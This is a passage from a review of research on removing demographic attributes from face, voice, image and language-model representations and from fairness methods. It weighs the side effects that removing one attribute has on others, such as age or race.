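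Melzi and colleagues improved the result by first rotating the templates into principal components, the directions in which they vary most. After the researchers deleted nearly all the components, the average probe accuracy for the three attributes was 42.8%, where chance is about 39%. But recognition then had an error rate of 34.5%, where random answers would give 50%. Keeping the five largest components reduced the error rate to 13.6% but raised the probes' average accuracy to 48.7%. Three ways of combining the attributes differed little by the end: deleting coordinates for each attribute in turn, adding up their importance scores, and treating every combination of sex, age and ethnicity as its own class.

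*ASPECD* (Rot, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) splits each template into an identity part and an attribute part instead of deleting coordinates. It then replaces the attribute part with its average over the training data and reassembles the template. It applies separate modules for gender and ethnicity, one after the other.

The order matters a great deal. On templates from the CosFace network, the gender probe's AUROC fell by 22% with gender first and by 10% with ethnicity first, and the ethnicity probe's fell by 10% and 21%. This is the pattern one would expect from erasers fitted separately and applied in sequence. The cost to recognition also depends on the order. The table gives the share of genuine matches that the system rejects when it accepts 1% of impostors, with the last column calculated from the reported increases:

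| Recognition network | Original | Ethnicity, then gender | Gender, then ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 1.1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| FaceNet | 4.8% | 7.6% | 37% |
| ArcFace | 6.9% | 14.3% | 50% |
| AdaFace | 1.4% | 2.8% | 17% |
| MagFace | 1.3% | 2.0% | 7% |

Rot and colleagues suggest that removing attributes in some orders makes it harder to separate identity from the attribute. When ethnicity was removed first, their method usually preserved recognition better than Multi-IVE. At equal gender leakage on MagFace templates, the system rejected 2% of genuine matches with their method and 50% with Multi-IVE, although Multi-IVE did slightly better on CosFace.

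These face studies show how removing several attributes affects task performance, but not how removing one attribute affects another. Melzi and colleagues always removed all three together, and when Rot and colleagues removed one, they reported results only for that attribute.

### Voices

Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) ran the most recent test on voices in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*. They trained a network on recordings of 8,967 English speakers to recognise whether two clips come from the same recording, and used its vectors to verify speakers' identities. To reduce the information about gender, age and accent in the vectors, they used three adversaries, one for each attribute, at the same strength.

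| | Before removal | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, nonlinear probe | 91% | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| Age, nonlinear probe | 45% | 47% | 48% | 47% |

Gender became much harder to detect, but age did not, although the removal targeted both. Raising the removal strength from 1 to 5 also did a lot of damage to the task, speaker verification, where AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62.

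This is limited evidence that removing gender need not affect age, because the network encoded little about age in the first place. The probe scored 45% on age, while the largest of the three age groups contains 56% of the speakers, although the comparison is rough because the training compensated for unequal group sizes. Olijslager and colleagues also didn't remove attributes one at a time. A second design, which splits the vector into a demographic part and a remainder, left speaker verification near chance, so its lower leakage is weak evidence of selective removal.

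Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) got clearer results in *MaSS*, using AudioMNIST, a set of recordings of 60 people reading out the digits from 0 to 9. They trained a network to alter the recordings' vectors so that an adversary could no longer identify chosen attributes. Their loss also contains a term for each attribute that the vectors should keep. When they removed only gender and listed age among the attributes to keep, the age classifier retained 96% of its original advantage over guessing. When they removed accent as well, it retained 92%. Cross-effects can be very small if the training explicitly protects the other attribute.

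### Why the cross-effects differ

Correlated labels set a limit on how much age information can survive. Chen and colleagues prove that if a representation reveals at most *m* bits about gender, the information it contains about age is at most

*m* + H(age | gender)

H(age | gender) is the uncertainty about a person's age group that remains once their gender is known. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women are old, the uncertainty about age group is 1 bit, and 0.72 bits remain once gender is known. Hiding gender completely then loses at least 0.28 bits of information about age. With the much weaker imbalance imagined earlier for the tweets, the minimum loss is only 0.015 bits, less than 2% of the total, which is far too little to make the cross-effects in the tweet experiments unavoidable.

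A more promising explanation is that the tasks require different amounts of information. To detect whether a tweet mentions someone, a network can discard everything except one number. To reconstruct a film history, the vector has to describe a person's taste in some detail, so an encoder that hid gender by discarding everything would reconstruct the history poorly. Neither Escobedo and colleagues nor the tweet studies test this explanation, so applying it to their results is an inference.

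The study by Chen and colleagues does test the general idea. They removed gender from photographs of faces with six methods and did not tell any of them that age should survive. Three of the methods had no incentive to preserve unlabelled content. The other three did, either because they penalised changes to the image or, in MaSS, because one had to be able to match each altered photograph to its original. The table shows how much of the classifiers' original advantage over guessing remained:

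| Method | Preserves unlabelled content | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALR | No | 1% | 0% |
| BDQ | No | 0% | 0% |
| PPDAR | No | 0% | 0% |
| GAP | Yes | 0% | 49% |
| MSDA | Yes | 31% | 79% |
| MaSS | Yes | 0% | 74% |

All six methods used the same faces and labels, but the loss of age information ranged from about a fifth to all of it. The gender figures are probably too optimistic because they come from the adversaries used in training rather than from new probes. The age figures come from classifiers trained on the altered images.

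The methods differ in other ways, but Chen and colleagues also ran a comparison that changed only the matching term. On the spoken digits, they removed gender, accent, age and speaker identity, then checked whether a classifier could still recognise the digit. The classifier kept 97% of its advantage over guessing with the matching term, but only 18% without it. Correlated labels can't explain this loss, because all the speakers read the same digits and the digit is therefore unrelated to the removed attributes. The loss is what one would expect from unselective removal.

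However, a demanding task does not prevent cross-effects by itself. Predicting ratings also requires a detailed picture of each user, but Bose and Hamilton still found large cross-effects. These probably depend on the balance between the pressure to keep information and the pressure to hide it. Bose and Hamilton gave their adversaries a high weight, and the rating error shows that the vectors lost a good deal of useful content.

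Other differences could also contribute. The tweet probes could benefit from recognising individual authors, whereas the film probes were tested only on new users. The film study treated age as a number, so its adversarial training only had to stop the vector from improving a numerical guess at age. Hiding five age groups is stricter, because a vector can reveal that someone is either very young or very old without improving that guess.

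An experimenter could test this directly by training two networks on the tweets, one only to detect mentions and the other also to reconstruct the tweet from its vector. The next step would be to remove gender from both until new probes detect it equally well in each. The probes should be tested only on new authors, so that they can't rely on recognizing individuals. If the need for a richer representation explains the difference, age leakage should fall much less in the second network.

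## Wide comparisons of side effects on attributes nobody targeted

The experiments on tweets, films, faces and voices each tested a few methods on a few networks. Larger studies have applied many methods to many models and checked the effects on untargeted attributes. Most measured stereotypes in language models, or gaps between groups in a system's decisions, rather than leakage. These stereotypes and gaps often got worse for the untargeted attributes. In the tweet experiments, by contrast, removing gender usually made age harder to detect too. These findings are compatible, because a representation can reveal less about age while the system treats age groups less equally.

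### Leakage in image embeddings

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, did measure leakage. They worked with CLIP, a network that gives an image and a matching text similar embeddings, and with FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with gender, seven races and nine age groups. Their method finds the directions for one attribute with INLP and deletes a chosen number of them from CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors. It then adds the same constant vector to every embedding, which doesn't affect what a probe can learn. Linear probes for all three attributes gave these accuracies:

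| Attribute removed | Directions | Race probe | Gender probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| Race | 5 | 27.5% | 94.7% | 59.9% |
| Race | 10 | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| Gender | 5 | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| Gender | 10 | 71.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| Age | 5 | 69.6% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| Age | 10 | 30.8% | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| Random guessing | | 14.3% | 50% | 11.1% |

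Deleting five directions greatly reduced the leakage of the target attribute and changed five of the six non-target scores by less than one point. The sixth, the race score when age was the target, fell by 1.8 points. With ten directions, removing race or age also hid much of the other two attributes, but removing gender still left race and age unchanged.

Ten directions are only about 2% of the 512, so compression can't explain the damage. Oddly, removing ten age directions hid gender better than removing ten gender directions did. One possible reason is that the "ten directions" were actually ten rounds of the method. According to the paper's formulas, each round deletes up to one direction per class, so ten rounds would have deleted up to 90 dimensions for age but no more than 20 for gender.

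The same paper criticises an earlier method, SFID, which replaces the 100 coordinates that best predict an attribute. The top 100 for gender include 31 of the top 100 for age and 37 of those for race, which Zhao and colleagues call severe entanglement. But two random sets of 100 would share about 20, and age and race share exactly 20. Replacing the coordinates also changed each probe's score by less than one point, for both the target and the other attributes. Overlapping coordinates are therefore poor evidence of a cross-effect.

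Removing five directions lowered accuracy at recognising 52 occupations in photographs by only 0.4 to 1.4 points on three networks. The paper doesn't report task results for ten directions, where the cross-effects appeared.

### Stereotypes in language models

The broadest test on language models comes from Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*. They took ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from seven families including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In each model they tried to reduce stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, one at a time, with four techniques:

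- Logit steering deletes a bias direction from the vectors in the next-to-last layer. The direction comes from comparing phrases such as "He is" and "She is".
- Activation patching deletes the same direction in each of the last five layers.
- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid the stereotype.
- BiasEdit trains a small network that changes some of the model's weights.

The test, StereoSet, presents a sentence that mentions a group, followed by a stereotyped continuation, one that contradicts the stereotype and one that is irrelevant. The stereotype score *s* is the percentage of items for which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more probable than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score is the percentage for which at least one of these two is more probable than the irrelevant continuation. The main results use a combination of the two:

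combined score = coherence × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

The study tested each of 160 interventions on all four dimensions. The combined score for the targeted dimension improved significantly in 20.6% of cases. For the other dimensions, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases, far more often than expected by chance. The paper does not report the corresponding share of significant improvements outside the target, although some of the stereotype scores there did improve. The largest average drop outside the target was 3.2 points, for profession when the target was race. Its p-value was about 0.03, so it would not be significant after correcting for the 16 pairs of target and tested dimension.

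The combined score can fall without stereotypes getting stronger, because it also depends on coherence. A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If an intervention lowers coherence to 85 and leaves the stereotype score unchanged, the combined score falls to 68. Coherence can also fall while a stereotype weakens. BiasEdit produced the three largest reductions of a non-target stereotype, and in one of them coherence fell by more than 20%.

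Many of the interventions also failed to reduce the bias they targeted. Logit steering lowered the targeted stereotype score in 35% of runs, activation patching in 42.5% and prompt debiasing in 45%, whereas an intervention with no systematic effect would lower it in about half. Two of the techniques delete a direction from earlier layers but estimate it in the final layer, which could be part of the reason. Only BiasEdit usually lowered the score (in 72.5% of runs), and it trains on StereoSet examples. The side effects therefore mostly reflect disturbing a language model, and only partly the successful removal of a bias.

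Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations outside the target, followed by gender. Chand and colleagues suggest that models entangle religion with other topics, but also note that the test has few items on religion and gender. It has 78 items on religion and 242 on gender, compared with 827 on profession and 976 on race, so a changed preference on one religion item moves the religion stereotype score by 1.3 points. Small samples produce extreme values in both directions, as happened here. Antonio Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that standard measures often flag unfairness in small groups that is essentially noise, and recommends tests that account for group size.

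### Unequal decisions

Other comparisons concern software that makes decisions about people from tabular data such as income, criminal record or medical history. This software usually has no embedding to probe. Researchers measure gaps between groups in the rate of favourable decisions or in the rates of correct and incorrect decisions.

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 methods for improving fairness on five datasets, each with two sensitive attributes. They used each method to make decisions fairer for one attribute, then checked fairness for the other. With four types of model and three measures of fairness, this gave 120 cases per method, and they repeated each experiment 20 times. The table shows six of the methods. "Much worse" means a statistically significant change with a large effect size.

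| Method | What it changes | Other attribute worse | Much worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Training data, by adding synthetic people | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Decisions about borderline cases | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | Training objective | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training objective | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Reweighting | Weight of each training example | 49.2% | 2.5% |
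| Equalized odds processing | Final decisions | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 11 methods | | 57.5% | 29.1% |

A method with no real effect on the other attribute would still make it slightly worse in about half the cases, so the average of 57.5% is less alarming than it sounds. Reweighting fits that description. The last column is more informative and shows that the serious side effects come mainly from certain methods.

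Reject option classification shows how side effects on untargeted attributes can arise. It gives borderline cases a favourable decision if they belong to the disadvantaged group and an unfavourable one if they don't. If the target is sex, a non-white man near the threshold is refused and a white woman is accepted. Chen and colleagues argue that these two groups are especially likely to be near the threshold, because each has one advantage and one disadvantage. Closing the gap between the sexes can then widen the gap between races.

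Among the five datasets, side effects were most frequent in the one on 30,000 credit card customers, which has sex and age as its attributes. Targeting sex made decisions less fair with respect to age in 84.1% of cases, and targeting age made them less fair with respect to sex in 76.5%.

Accuracy hardly changed when both attributes were included from the start, falling by 2.4% on average compared with 2.1% for one attribute. The average loss in F-score, which gives more weight to the rarer class, rose from 0.8% to 1.7%. Most of that increase comes from one method, Prejudice Remover, whose loss rose from 3.4% to 10.4%. Without it, the average loss rises from about 0.6% to 0.9%. Four of the 11 methods had a better F-score with two attributes than with one.

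#### Changing only the sensitive attribute

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, compared seven methods on the same five datasets with six types of model. Two of the seven are versions of their own method, correlation tuning, which edits the training data until the sensitive attribute no longer correlates with the label.

Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women in the training data have the favourable label. Correlation tuning picks 20 of those 60 men at random and records them as women, leaving their labels and other features unchanged. The data then contain 80 men and 120 women, and half of each group has the favourable label. Because other features can still act as stand-ins for gender, a second version searches for the number of changes that best balances fairness and performance.

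The table gives the average change in one measure of unfairness, the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates:

| Method | Targeted attribute | Other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | −12.9% | +92.7% |
| FairGenerate | −32.9% | +95.5% |
| LTDD | −9.8% | −0.2% |
| FairMask | −41.2% | +3.5% |
| MirrorFair | −51.9% | −1.0% |
| Correlation tuning, simple | −54.6% | +0.1% |
| Correlation tuning, optimised | −58.1% | +0.3% |

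Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, the two methods that add synthetic people, nearly doubled the gap for the attribute they did not target. Xiao and colleagues argue that adding, deleting or relabelling examples disturbs the correlations among all features and labels, while changing only the recorded gender does not affect the link between age and the label. For the same reason, a developer can adjust gender and then age without undoing the first correction, whereas applying a second, separately fitted eraser can undo it. Combinations of gender and age can still be correlated with the label after both corrections.

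A method with a near-zero average effect can still have side effects, because increases in some cases can cancel out decreases in others. Chen and colleagues found that FairMask made the other attribute worse in exactly half of their cases, and much worse in 18.3%. Many of the original gaps were only 2 to 6 percentage points, so a doubled gap may have grown by only a few points.

#### Removing attributes without naming them

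In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (June 2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues tested a method that targets no specific attribute. They trained classifiers on embeddings from BERT, Llama and Mistral to predict whether readers would find an answer on the question site Stack Exchange helpful. To remove information about who wrote an answer, the method finds the 50 directions in which the embeddings of answers covary most with those of the self-descriptions in their authors' profiles, and deletes those directions.

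They compared this with deleting 50 random directions and with a version that uses labels for the attribute in question. The measure is the gap in true positive rates between groups of authors, in percentage points. These figures average the paper's results over four Stack Exchange communities:

| Attribute | Gap before | Random directions | Using labels | Using profiles | Accuracy before and after using profiles |
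|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 67.0%, 65.3% |
| Gender | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 56.1%, 54.5% |
| Country | 9.6 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 62.8%, 60.6% |
| Reputation on the site | 9.8 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 67.0%, 65.3% |
| Activity on the site | 8.6 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 65.8%, 64.0% |

A single removal reduced the gaps for four of the attributes by about half or more and lowered accuracy by around two points. But the gender gap shrank only slightly in three communities and grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points in the fourth, Stack Overflow. The gender data are a weak test because Shao and colleagues inferred gender from display names, and the classifier was right only 56% of the time on these data, where guessing gives 50%.

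The random directions are a useful control that the other wide comparisons lack. Deleting them changed the gaps only a little, so the loss of 50 dimensions does not by itself explain the reductions. The results don't show how much the embeddings still reveal about any attribute, and the study didn't include age.

### How a bias can grow while leakage stays the same or falls

Two studies of CLIP on FairFace show that removing gender can have very different effects on how easily race can be detected and on the racial mix of search results. Zhao and colleagues found that race was as easy to detect after they removed gender as before. *BendVLM*, a 2024 paper on removing bias from such models, reports an experiment in which researchers also removed gender, then searched the photographs by hair colour. They measured the racial imbalance of the results with a divergence that is zero when the racial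 mix matches the reference. The imbalance rose from 0.606 to 0.826 with ordinary projection, and to between 0.837 and 0.877 with three other methods that include a projection step. It was 0.594 when the researchers left out the projection and only equalised the similarity scores between genders.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a search for blond hair ranks photographs by

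2 × hair + 2 × gender + 1 × race

where the three quantities are independent and vary equally. Race then accounts for 1/9 of the variation in the scores, because the squared weights are 4, 4 and 1. Deleting gender leaves 2 × hair + 1 × race, and race now accounts for 1/5. Race has nearly twice as much influence on the ranking, although the embeddings contain exactly as much information about it as before.

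Walter Gerych, a researcher quoted in the MIT article *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"* (Ouyang, 2026), says that projection will "inadvertently squish everything around". His team's newer method, WRING, rotates part of the embedding instead of deleting it. Ouyang reports that WRING significantly reduced the targeted bias without increasing others, but that so far it works mainly on models like CLIP.

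A stereotype score can rise even when leakage falls, because it counts how often the model prefers the stereotyped continuation, not how strongly. Suppose a test consists of sentences about old people, half about men and half about women. The model's preference for the stereotype is the sum of an age term, which is +1, and a gender term, which is +2 for men and −2 for women. The model prefers the stereotype for men (+3) but not for women (−1), so its score is the ideal 50. An intervention then deletes the gender term and, as a cross-effect, halves the age term. The preference is now +0.5 for everyone, and the score rises to 100 because the gender term no longer offsets the age term for women.

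Decisions can become less equal without any change to a representation. Reject option classification was among the methods with the most frequent side effects, even though it only changes a model's answers and so can't affect leakage from the model's internal vectors. Fair-SMOTE instead trains a new model on different data. If that model computes embeddings, retraining could also raise leakage, as adversarial removal can.

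### The search for causes

Both large surveys propose an explanation for the side effects, but neither tests it directly. Chen and colleagues looked at the correlation between the two attributes in each dataset. If the same people were advantaged on both, improving fairness for one should also improve it for the other. Across ten combinations of dataset and target, side effects were rarer when this correlation was more positive (rank correlation −0.64).

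The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because each dataset appears twice with the same correlation, leaving only five data points. Averaging the two results for each dataset gives a rank correlation of −0.5, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few points. Two of the datasets, from medical surveys in 2015 and 2016, have almost identical correlations between sex and race (−0.015 and −0.016), yet fairness for the untargeted attribute got worse in 69% of cases in one and 50% in the other. All the correlations lie between −0.07 and 0.10, so one attribute barely predicts the other in these data. Correlated labels are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the large side effects, which also differed greatly between methods applied to the same data.

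Chand and colleagues attribute their results to overlapping representations of gender, race, religion and profession inside the models. They computed a direction for each of these topics and could have compared the angles between the directions with the size of the side effects, but the paper reports no angles or probes. Prompt debiasing and BiasEdit don't use the directions. A general loss of coherence could also lower the combined score on every dimension, even if the model stored the four topics separately.

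*When Debiasing Backfires* (2026) looked for the cause of such side effects inside language models whose training text or input had been changed to reduce stereotypes. The researchers traced how attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different words, flows through the layers. The side effects occurred without large changes in that flow, and standard benchmarks often missed them.
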